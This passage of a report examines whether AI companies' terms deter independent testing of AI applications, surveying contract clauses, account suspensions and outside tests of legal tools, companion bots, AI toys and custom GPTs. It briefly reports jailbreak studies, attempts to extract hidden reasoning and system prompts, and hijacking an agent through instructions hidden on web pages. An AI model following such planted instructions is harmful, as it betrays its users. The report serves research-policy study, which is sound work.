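If the company closed her account, she would have trouble getting it back. The Ninth Circuit recently rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reported. The court held that Meta was protected by Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. It is less clear that Section 230 would protect Brackenby, which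 does not publish what its pupils write. But Brackenby would probably not need that protection if its terms let it close accounts at will.

### Whether a benchmark clause is enforceable

Breyer's reasoning may not help someone who breaks a benchmark clause. In the CCDH case, the alleged breach was the scraping, but the lost advertising came from the reports. If the tester promised not to publish, publishing is the breach, and the cancelled subscriptions result directly from it. Brackenby's maker could cite *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, a 1991 Supreme Court case about two newspapers that promised a source anonymity and then named him. He lost his job, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not bar him from suing over the broken promise. The tester would reply that the reporters made Cohen a deliberate, personal promise, while she ticked a box, and that Cohen was not seeking damages for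 harm to his reputation.

The best-known case about such a clause is the New York attorney general's suit against Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software. The company told customers on its disks and download page that they could not publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its consent. It invoked this rule against *Network World*, a trade magazine that had published an unfavorable review of the company's firewall software in 1999. In January 2003, Justice Marilyn Shafer ordered the company to stop using the wording.

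Shafer found the restriction deceptive because Network Associates had listed it among the "rules and regulations" for installing the software, which could lead customers to think that it came from some law and not just from the company. Her order removed the wording for everyone, so it helped reviewers and business customers as well as consumers. But she did not hold that every benchmark clause is void, and her reasoning does not easily apply to Cognition and Luma AI, which put their clauses openly in their contracts.

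The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids contract terms that stop an individual from publishing a review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of a seller's goods or services. It applies to form contracts, which are standard contracts that the customer has no real chance to negotiate. The Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce the Act. A tester sued under such a term can also use the Act as a defence, because the term is void from the start.

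The Act does not exclude academics. A researcher who pays for her own Brackenby subscription is an individual with a form contract, and her study of 600 messages is a performance assessment. But several kinds of tester get less from it:

- A business or university that signs Cognition's agreement is not an individual, and a contract it negotiated is not a form contract.
- A researcher who works under her university's licence may not be a party to the contract at all.
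- Someone with a free account may fall outside the Act, which covers contracts used in "selling or leasing" goods or services.

It also protects only the publication, so the maker could still sue over the script and the false name. And it lets companies keep trade secrets and confidential business information, which might include the system prompt, out of reviews.

Copyright preemption could help some of the people the Act does not cover. Test scores are facts, which nobody can own, and a ban on publishing them resembles the private control over free information that troubled Alsup. The company would answer that it is enforcing a promise of confidentiality, which courts usually treat as different from copyright. That answer is stronger against a business that negotiated the promise than against a customer who ticked a box, so a benchmark clause may well be enforceable against the business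 but is probably unenforceable against an individual who pays for a consumer app.

### Indemnities, venue and damages caps

Other terms determine where the dispute takes place and who pays for it. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI products, collected between January and May 2025. The products came from a list of the 50 most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. The study excluded companies that rely heavily on private contracts, so its figures represent consumer apps better than business software.

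In the draft's results, 54.7% of the products had arbitration clauses and 51.2% had class-action waivers. A footnote gives 51% and 47%, which do not match the counts in the draft's own tables. On either set of figures, both clauses were less common than in an earlier study of online terms generally, which found them in 66% and 65% of contracts.

| Term | Products, out of 86 | Effect on a tester whom the company sues |
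|---|---|---|
| Choice of law | 79 (91.9%) | The company usually picks the law of its home state or country |
| Indemnity from the user | 75 (87.2%) | She may have to cover claims that other people bring against the company |
| Cap on damages | 72 (83.7%) | Little or none, because the caps protect the company |
| Choice of venue | 70 (81.4%) | She may have to defend herself far from home |
| Arbitration | 47 (54.7%) | A private arbitrator may decide the case instead of a court |
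| Class-action waiver | 44 (51.2%) | None, because she is one defendant |
| Confidential proceedings | 13 (15.1%) | The public may never hear about the dispute |

The indemnity could be the most expensive of these. Breaking the terms was enough to trigger it in 64 of the 75 products that had one, and 59 covered lawyers' fees. Courts often read an indemnity as covering only claims by outsiders unless its wording clearly goes further, so it might not require the researcher to pay the company's costs of suing her. But if she tested Brackenby's tools with hidden instructions and exposed another pupil's essay, the pupil's family might sue the maker, and the maker could use the indemnity to recover its losses from her.

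The damages caps limit only what a user can recover from the company, to as little as $50 for one product. They would therefore matter to the researcher only if she brought her own claim, for instance over a wrongly closed account.

Arbitration clauses often still let the company sue in court. Of the 47 products with an arbitration clause, 28 exempted disputes over intellectual property and eight exempted suits that seek only an injunction. Janitor AI, a chatbot service, also exempted defamation and CFAA claims, which are among the claims a company would be most likely to bring against a critic. If a case does go to arbitration and the tester wins, the decision sets no public precedent that other testers could cite.

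A venue clause may help the tester. The most common choice, in 33 products, was Northern California, where Alsup and Breyer made their rulings and where the anti-SLAPP law applies. A company can still try to sue elsewhere. X sued Media Matters, a watchdog group, in Ireland over a critical article, and Media Matters tried to bring the dispute to California, relying on X's own terms. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit let the Irish case continue because Media Matters had waited too long (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

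### The European right to test software

European Union law gives some users a right to test that no contract can remove. Article 5(3) of the 2009 Software Directive lets a person with the right to use a copy of a computer program "observe, study or test" how it functions, without the owner's permission, to work out the ideas and principles behind it. The person may do this only while running, displaying or storing the program in ways they are already entitled to. Article 8 makes contrary contract terms void. The United Kingdom kept equivalent rules after it left the EU.

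The EU's Court of Justice applied this right in 2012 in a dispute between SAS Institute, which makes statistical software, and World Programming, a British company that had bought a licence and studied the software to write a rival product. The court held that a licensee may study how a program works even if the licence restricts what the program may be used for, as long as the licensee does not infringe the owner's copyright in doing so.

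The Directive refers to "a copy", and the Court of Justice does not appear to have extended this right to hosted services. A European researcher could rely on the right to study Brackenby's behavior if it ran entirely on the pupil's phone, but the phone holds little more than the interface. The system prompt, filters and model are on servers, and she has no copy of them. She could still argue that she runs the program every time she sends a message, and that a company should not be able to escape the rule by moving its software to a server.

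There are other difficulties besides hosting. Someone who measures how often an app gives dangerous advice may not be looking for the ideas and principles behind it. The right to test also does not expressly include permission to publish the results, and a model's weights may not count as a computer program.

A lack of copyright in AI models could leave European testers worse off than American ones. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered Ryanair's attempt to stop a price-comparison site from scraping its flight data. It held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected the data, the user rights in the Database Directive did not apply, so Ryanair was free to restrict use by contract. If the court reasoned the same way about AI models, a lack of copyright would strengthen a company's terms in Europe, while Henderson and Lemley argue that it weakens them in the United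 States.

EU law separately protects consumers by not binding them to unfair standard terms. A parent who tests Brackenby at home could invoke that rule, but a university researcher would probably not count as a consumer, because she is testing the app as part of her job.

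## Do these terms deter research in practice?

A company that could never win much money by suing a researcher may still stop her work by closing her account, or she may drop the project for fear of what the company might do. Companies have suspended and threatened some testers, and many more researchers say they are afraid. It is much harder to know how many studies that fear has prevented.

### Suspensions and threats

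Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest work. Midjourney suspended researchers most often. The team withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity, so a reader can't tell how many people the companies suspended or what those people had typed.

They describe only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist who kept opening new Midjourney accounts to finish his work on copied images. Midjourney gave no refunds, so repeated suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it also blocked credit cards and email addresses. It then added a warning to its terms that if users knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property and this costs Midjourney money, the company will "come find You and collect that money from You". The clause is aimed at infringers rather than researchers, but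 a researcher who deliberately asks for a frame from a film, to prove that the model will produce it, might reasonably worry that the clause applies to her.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers and shows only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI emailed users who tried to extract the hidden reasoning, accusing them of trying to circumvent safeguards and warning that they could lose access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, managed Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI and complained that the warning hindered his safety testing. A warning is milder than a ban, but a tester who receives one may stop her work to keep her access.

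In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, a study of political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook called this scraping and said it was protecting privacy in line with a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order, but an FTC official replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Volunteers could keep using the extension, but the researchers lost access to Facebook's data tools, which they also needed for other studies. AI researchers have a similar worry. In an article published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and seven others argue that the risk of losing an account may deter people who depend on it for other work, even if nobody threatens to sue.

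Some recent suspensions seem to have been mistakes. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) summarized reporting by 404 Media that OpenAI had warned or banned some users of Codex, its coding agent, for "cyber abuse", including one who had been reverse engineering Samsung televisions. Two weeks after the first reports of bans, on October 12, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming. These people were using Codex to examine other products, not testing Codex itself, so the bans do not appear to have been an attempt to suppress criticism of it. But a tester whose prompts look like an attack could lose her account in the same way, even if no one at the company objected to her research. She might also have trouble getting it back, since in early 2024 Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only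 three of seven AI companies.

Clear cases of an application company suspending or suing someone for testing its product are hard to find. The closest case involves Cluely, an AI assistant that watches a user's screen and listens to the microphone to help with interviews and meetings. In June 2025 the security researcher Jack Cable, posting as cablej, published its hidden instructions in *Cluely System prompt*. The next month Techdirt's *Ctrl-Alt-Speech*, a podcast about online speech, discussed his complaint that Cluely had sent a "bogus DMCA". A DMCA notice is a request for a website to remove material that infringes copyright, made under a different part of the law from Section 1201.

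Cluely's notice seems to have been aimed at the prompt, which would make it an attempt to stop publication rather than testing. It doesn't seem to have deterred other testers. *Hacking Cluely*, by the security firm Hacktron, describes a vulnerability the firm found in the app at about the same time.

### What researchers say they fear

In March 2024 Longpre and his co-authors released an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research from lawsuits and account closures. More than 350 people signed it. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers argued in a 2024 memorandum to the Copyright Office, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, that so many signatures showed "broad marketplace concern and high likelihood of chilling effect".

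The signatures show concern, but they are much weaker evidence of how much research has been lost. People signed the letter to support a proposal and were not asked whether they had given up a project. The signatories could include people who had never had any trouble, and researchers who had abandoned studies might never have seen the letter.

At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Longpre said that he and others in his laboratory at MIT had considered projects to evaluate OpenAI's systems. They read the terms and emailed the company, which never replied, and they were left with "lingering concerns" about liability. Steven Englund, a lawyer for film, music, video game and news companies, took this to mean that the laboratory had discontinued a project, but Longpre had said only that they were thinking about starting some. His testimony is still one of the few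 accounts of a named group hesitating over particular research because of a company's terms.

Morgan Reed, who represented app developers, was sympathetic but thought better communication would solve the problem. "Heck, you could've emailed me," he told Longpre. He also defended companies that block unannounced testers. Longpre replied that thousands of researchers could not all negotiate with companies that had perhaps one or two people to answer them.

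HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, described a problem specific to products built on another company's model. Researchers hired to test a customer's application may find a flaw in the underlying model, whose provider has not authorized the test. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said there had been some concern about whether to report such flaws. Researchers who fear the provider's response could therefore decide not to report a flaw that only the provider can fix.

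Researchers can also respond to the risk by changing a study instead of abandoning it. Longpre et al. learned in discussions with colleagues that some researchers might test milder prompts, use text instead of more provocative images, or share their results only with close contacts. The Hacking Policy Council and its academic allies found a rare written example in a 2024 paper on automated jailbreaking. The researchers explained in a note that they had run only "a small experiment" because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. This is better evidence than a signature because they reported what they had cut and why, though the rate limits alone might have kept the experiment small.

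Researchers may also fear for their careers. In the October talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that researchers without connections to leading laboratories worried about losing their accounts and about hurting their chances of being hired by the companies they tested. Changing the terms might protect their accounts, but it couldn't make those companies willing to hire them.

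The U.S. Copyright Office accepted much of this account. In refusing the Section 1201 exemption, it found that companies' control over their closed systems was what inhibited the research. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), a senior official said at a press briefing that the harm came from rules in the providers' terms of service and safety guidelines. But the office had to decide only whether Section 1201 was the cause. It relied on the researchers' submissions and did not try to measure how much research the terms had prevented.

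### Testing continues anyway

Researchers often break these terms, usually without consequences. Longpre and colleagues, who want the terms changed, acknowledge that OpenAI's enforcement "is often lax". In one study submitted to the Copyright Office, researchers took thirteen "forbidden scenarios", including malware and fraud, from OpenAI's usage policy, tried jailbreak prompts in each, and published the results.

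In June 2026 the British security firm Mindgard reported that a slightly altered version of a popular prompt made ChatGPT produce sexualized and violent images, and OpenAI said it had acted on the findings (B2B News, *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test*, 2026). Wang and colleagues published their comparison, although their scripts may have broken the providers' terms.

Researchers can also switch to downloadable models, which a provider can't cut off. Much red teaming uses Meta's open-weight Llama models, which don't require an account. Some of the people who used Codex to examine their devices have also moved to models that run on their own computers. The terms may be part of the reason, but downloaded models also give researchers deeper access and don't change halfway through a study, so their popularity is weak evidence that the terms deter research. Brackenby's tester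 can't switch, because the parts of the app other than the model aren't available to download.

A study may also go unpublished for reasons unrelated to any contract. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems during a two-day exercise run under a US government program. The government has not published the results, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Other studies fail because the money runs out or a student graduates.

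### The studies that nobody sees

The number of published studies doesn't show how much research the terms deter, because a researcher who reads Brackenby's terms and decides to work on something else leaves no paper, suspended account or court file. If outsiders publish 50 critical studies of AI applications in a year, the terms could have prevented only a few studies if 55 were planned, but might have prevented most of them if 200 were planned.

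Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their account draws on people who chose to do safety research and leaves out those who decided against it or were deterred by the legal uncertainty. This omission probably makes deterrence look smaller than it is. But campaigns and hearings attract people with a grievance, which makes deterrence look larger. There is no good reason to think the two errors cancel out.

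The number of researchers a company suspends doesn't show whether its terms deter research. A company that suspends nobody may be tolerant, or its terms may be so frightening that nobody tests its product. Many suspensions would show that the company was hostile, but also that many people had tested its product despite the terms.

Measuring deterrence would require finding researchers before they decide whether to go ahead. University ethics boards and legal offices would be a good place to start, because they see some projects that are never finished. A survey could ask everyone who submitted a proposal to test an AI product whether they changed or dropped it, and whether the reason was the terms, the cost or something else. This survey would miss people who gave up before writing a proposal. Surveying all the doctoral students in a field would reach more of them, but it would depend on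 their memories.

An experiment would be more convincing. Several application companies could give written permission to a random half of the teams that wanted to test their products, while the other half worked under the ordinary terms. The organizers would then compare how many teams in each half finished and published. With 100 teams in each half, there would be just enough data to distinguish a completion rate of 75% from one of 60%. The companies willing to take part would probably be the least intimidating ones, so the result might understate the effect at other companies.

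A cheaper method would compare published research before and after a company changes its terms. OpenAI, for instance, extended its legal promise to academic safety research in early 2024. But its products were also changing and gaining users, so the comparison would also need to include a similar company whose terms had stayed the same.

Companies already hold some of the most useful data. They could publish how many accounts they suspend for breaking each rule, how many of those users say they were doing research, and how many get their accounts back.

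### Would a small company behave differently?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns large providers and platforms. HackerOne raised the issue of models inside other companies' products with the Copyright Office, but the office noted that HackerOne had supplied no evidence. Any prediction of what a company like Brackenby's maker would do therefore rests mostly on inference.

A tester has some reasons to fear a small company less than a large one. If she lost her Brackenby account, she would lose a subscription and one study, while losing an OpenAI account could interrupt the rest of her laboratory's work. She is also less likely to want a job at a small company. The company may have no team that looks for misuse and little money for a lawsuit.

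But a small company has more to lose from a bad result. OpenAI can survive a report that ChatGPT mishandles distressed teenagers, but the same report about Brackenby might lead every school that uses it to cancel. If a researcher's jailbreak attempts trigger a warning from the model provider, the maker's safest response is to close her account at once, whatever it thinks of her research. A threatening letter or a takedown notice also costs far less than a lawsuit.

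Researchers could avoid some of this by asking permission first, but that is harder with small companies. Harley Geiger, who coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, told the Copyright Office that an online shop using another company's model may have no research program of its own. A researcher comparing twenty homework apps would have to write to twenty companies, many of which probably have no one assigned to handle such requests.

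## Which applications have been tested by outsiders, and what was found?

Outsiders have tested AI toys, companion and therapy chatbots, legal research tools and thousands of small chatbots inside ChatGPT. They found serious failures in each group, though they often chose products they already suspected. The companies publish little that a reader could compare with the results.

### What companies disclose

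Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents they studied. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists the eight: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. The team found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 fields. The share of fields without public information was 66% for enterprise agents, which businesses use to automate their work, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

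The AI Agent Index found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and found documented third-party tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Four agents had their own safety evaluations: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Companies that make their own models built all of these products, so the Index lists no third-party tests or safety evaluations for wrappers. According to the Index's website, 13 of the agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy. These include the four with safety evaluations, and the other nine disclose none.

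A blank field shows only that the team found no information. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Outsiders had tested some of the agents whose makers reported nothing. For example, the Index found no documented third-party testing of Perplexity's Comet browser, although in 2025 security researchers had published several ways to hijack it, such as hiding instructions on a web page.

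Some disclosures give too little detail to be useful. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it gives neither the method nor the results.

The Index describes the market at the end of 2025 and leaves out products built for a single field, such as AI tutors and legal assistants. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, still found that the agent ecosystem generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices. It also cites research in which agents often complied with harmful requests more readily than the same models did as chatbots.

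### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States. Both sell AI tools that answer questions by retrieving material from a legal database. The companies had advertised this design as a way to avoid hallucinations, the false statements that models generate.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly beforehand so they could not later pick those that made the tools look worst. Most were general legal questions or concerned recent legal changes and disagreements between courts. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The team graded every answer by hand. Another grader marked a sample of 48 answers without seeing the first grades, and the two sets of grades agreed 85% of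 the time.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source. In the lower half of the table, one hallucinated answer can have several causes.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
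| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving an inapplicable source | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The errors were often hard to spot. When the team asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool reported that a state court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law.

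Outside testers can rarely tell which layer failed, but here they could make a good guess because the tools list the documents they retrieve. Lexis+ AI often searched badly, while Westlaw's tool tended to find relevant documents and then misread them. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, so the application layer reduced hallucination but did not eliminate it. Testing only GPT-4 would have overstated the tools' error rates.

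Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research three times, so they published their first results on Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product. The company then granted access, and the researchers found that Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

The terms also limited the size of the study. LexisNexis forbids access by software, so the researchers pasted each question into the chat window. They cite these restrictions and the work of marking the answers as reasons for using only 202 questions.

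Their results are from spring 2024, and the companies have changed their products since. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests and stated more carefully that "our promise is not perfection". The questions were deliberately hard, so the percentages do not estimate how often a lawyer would encounter an error in ordinary work. The results were still enough to refute the claim that these tools had eliminated hallucinations.

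### Companion and therapy chatbots

Companion apps offer a simulated friend or partner. Common Sense Media's *Character.AI*, a review by a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, found that the app's safeguards for teenagers stopped working for some testers when they switched from typing to voice. Teenagers could then easily reach explicit sexual role-play and dangerous advice. The app also relied entirely on users to give their real age.

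Both faults are in the application layer. Character.AI is not a typical wrapper, since its founders had helped to develop language models at Google and the company built its own. The review concluded that nobody under 18 should use the app. It shows that the voice loophole existed, but not how often a teenager would encounter it, because it refers only to "some of our testers" and gives no failure rate.

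Since November 25, 2025, users under 18 have been unable to hold open-ended conversations with Character.AI's characters, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The review probably added to the pressure for this change, but the company also faced lawsuits from families and questions from regulators. To find out whether the change works, a tester would have to check what happens when a 15-year-old claims to be 20.

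Therapy chatbots come with a stronger promise than companion chatbots do. In 2025 Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues tested several public ones, including Noni on the support site 7 Cups and the Therapist character on Character.AI. They wrote messages from imaginary clients with symptoms such as delusions or suicidal thoughts and judged the replies against professional guidance for therapists.

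One test message said that the writer had just lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. The chatbot Noni expressed sympathy about the job and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. The chatbots responded appropriately less than 60% of the time, compared with 93% for licensed therapists.

The researchers also tested models such as GPT-4o directly and found some of the same failures, which suggests that the models were partly at fault. The application companies still share responsibility, because a company that sells a therapy product can add a check for messages like the one about bridges, whichever model it uses.

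### AI toys

Outsiders can easily test AI toys because anyone can buy one in a shop. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several for its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025. The worst result came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore-based company FoloToy. The bear told researchers where to find knives and matches and held long conversations about sex.

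OpenAI, whose service the bear used, suspended FoloToy that month for violating its policies, Michigan Public (2025) reported. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. OpenAI enforced its contract against FoloToy after an outside test, so the test had much of its effect through rules that can also make testing difficult.

PIRG tested seven toys for its next report, in November 2026, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes the results. Kumma had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. But the $120 GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which is marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The bunny had failed the year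 before, and Alilo had told NBC News it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review".

Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations went on, so a tester who asked each toy only a few questions might have passed both. The difference between Kumma and the bunny suggests that much depends on the toy maker, though PIRG could not see inside either product to find out what had changed.

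Other failures were unrelated to the model's answers. Two toys, the Curio Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet also unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, even in a mode that its maker says prevents new photographs.

Other organizations besides PIRG have tested AI toys. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* describes the broadcaster's own tests of five toys it bought in 2025. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) covers Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 and rates the overall risk of AI toys as "Unacceptable". Carley's *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children. That proportion depends heavily on what the testers asked, and a child at play would ask different questions.

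In March 2026 PIRG tested model providers rather than toys, by trying to get access to models as a toy developer would. Its researchers found that major AI companies required only an email address and a credit card. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, they built chatbots for a teddy bear in 15 minutes. PIRG also found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's technology, despite policies stating that these systems aren't suitable for children. OpenAI had suspended FoloToy only after a consumer group reported its bear, and a provider that barely checks new developers will often depend on outsiders to report problems.

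*AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that after the 2026 tests, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged. On November 23, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. Neither company agreed to this in its public reply. The coalition had counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone, far more than PIRG could test.

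### Thousands of small chatbots

The largest outside tests cover custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people configure inside ChatGPT by adding instructions, documents or connections to other services. OpenAI lists them in its GPT Store. They resemble small wrappers, except that OpenAI supplies the interface as well as the model.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store against three of the company's rules, on romantic companionship, academic dishonesty and other people's privacy. They found the chatbots by searching the store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacker". GPT-4o then wrote five blunt requests to suit each chatbot's description, and judged the replies. A chatbot failed if any of its five replies broke the rule.

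By this standard, 459 of the 782 chatbots (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for the romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for the academic ones and 7.4% for the cybersecurity ones. One of the most widely used chatbots in the study, which was described only as a tool for searching and summarizing documents, wrote an entire university essay on request.

The overall figure depends on how many chatbots of each kind the search produced, so it is not an estimate for the whole store. A breach of OpenAI's policy is also not necessarily harmful, and a chatbot that advertises itself as a girlfriend breaks the rule almost by definition. GPT-4o's judgments agreed with a human's in about 39 of 40 test cases, which is a small sample. The team also wrote some requests as stories or role-play, but dropped them from the main study because human markers could hardly agree on what counted as a violation.

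The study's comparison with ordinary ChatGPT best shows where the fault lies. The researchers sent 688 of the sets of requests to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4 and got the same verdict as for the custom chatbot 93% of the time. In 34 cases only the custom chatbot failed, and in 14 only ordinary ChatGPT did. Customization therefore raised the failure rate by about three percentage points, and most of the failures came from what OpenAI had supplied.

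Custom GPTs add very little to the underlying model, so the result may not hold for a product like Brackenby. Even so, the researchers traced some problems to the people who had configured the chatbots. For example, several romantic chatbots advertised similar services on other websites, which ordinary ChatGPT did not do.

OpenAI offers no API for custom GPTs, so the team's software operated the ChatGPT website through a logged-in browser. The software paused whenever it reached the paid-account limit of 50 messages every three hours. At that rate, one account would need nearly ten days to send five messages to each of the 782 chatbots. The model fees for writing the requests and judging the replies came to $10.06.

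The researchers state that this automation "contravenes OpenAI's terms of service". They defend it by saying that they had no other way to run the study and that it exposed significant safety risks. They planned to publish their code, except for the part that operates the website, which they would share only with researchers whose position and aims they had checked.

They also told OpenAI about their method and findings. Five days later, the company expressed interest and asked them to report each chatbot through a public form, which they considered unworkable for hundreds of chatbots. Seven of the reported chatbots disappeared from the store within two weeks, and the rest remained. OpenAI may have removed the seven because of the report.

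Other teams have tested even more custom GPTs for security flaws. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) ran automated tests on 1,000 and found some that broke OpenAI's policies and others that put malicious links in their answers. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) sampled 10,000 from a list of 100,000 and used scripts to try to make them reveal their instructions. The sample was chosen to include chatbots with fewer than 100 recorded conversations, which few people would otherwise have examined.

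### Regulators with legal powers

A regulator can demand documents that no outside tester could obtain. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm to children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Snap was the clearest example of a wrapper company, since its My AI chatbot runs on other companies' models.

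The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published a report on the companies' answers yet. Its similar study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024, which is long enough for a chatbot to go through many versions. The inquiry may already have influenced the companies. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced its restrictions on teenagers.

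Unlike outside testers, regulators can impose fines, and they have achieved more in individual cases. Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, partly because the app had no effective age check. In 2025 the authority fined the app's maker, Luka, €5 million and reported that the age check Luka had since added was still deficient. An outside tester could have found the same flaw by entering a false birth date.

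The FTC also acted against DoNotPay, a small company that advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC finalized the settlement in early 2025. Because the case concerned a claim that the company had no evidence to support, the FTC did not have to measure the quality of the chatbot's advice. The FTC could use the same approach with many small applications, but only where the companies behind them make specific promises.

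Officials sometimes publish guidance or question companies without testing the applications themselves. The eSafety Commissioner's guide to Character.AI states that its entries are not reviews or assessments. After PIRG's first reports, US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to toy companies to ask about their safeguards. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, describes a separate letter that urged the companies to publish their answers to the senators.

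### Which applications outsiders test

There seems to be no census of outside tests, so any general pattern has to be inferred from the published work, which concentrates on popular, cheap products open to consumers. A tester can buy a teddy bear for $99 or open a companion account for free, and the company can't refuse. Anyone can also see that a toy shouldn't tell a child where to find knives, whereas people with legal training had to mark every answer in the legal study.

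Products that businesses buy under individual contracts seem to get much less public scrutiny. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are partial exceptions, but they are unusually prominent and already supply law schools. Magesh and colleagues found that newer legal products, such as Harvey, were even harder to access. The law firm Paul Weiss had evaluated Harvey but had published no results. Other large customers probably run private tests too, which may help them choose a product, but smaller buyers and the public learn nothing from these tests.

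Small applications are harder to generalize about. Most of the custom GPTs that Rodriguez and colleagues tested had fewer than 1,000 recorded chats, so obscurity alone does not prevent testing. But the same software could test hundreds of them because they were all available in one store, through one account and one interface. Independent apps each have their own sign-up page, terms and message limits, so a researcher has to set up testing separately for each one.

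Brackenby would be cheap and easy to join, yet it might go untested for years because nobody outside a few schools had heard of it. A news report about a frightening conversation could quickly lead outsiders to test it. Testers tend to choose products they expect to have problems, and journalists are more likely to report a toy that fails than one that passes, so the high failure rates in these studies probably overstate how often AI applications fail in general. The studies also don't measure failures in products that no outsider has tested.

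## Do researcher access programs and safe harbors reach applications?

A researcher who wants to test Brackenby without breaking its terms could look for a company that already permits testing. The large model providers give some researchers free credits, pay others for finding flaws, and promise not to sue people who follow their rules. Almost all of these arrangements cover only the provider's own models and websites. A few application companies make similar promises about their own software, but they can't give permission on behalf of the company whose model they use.

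### What the model providers offer

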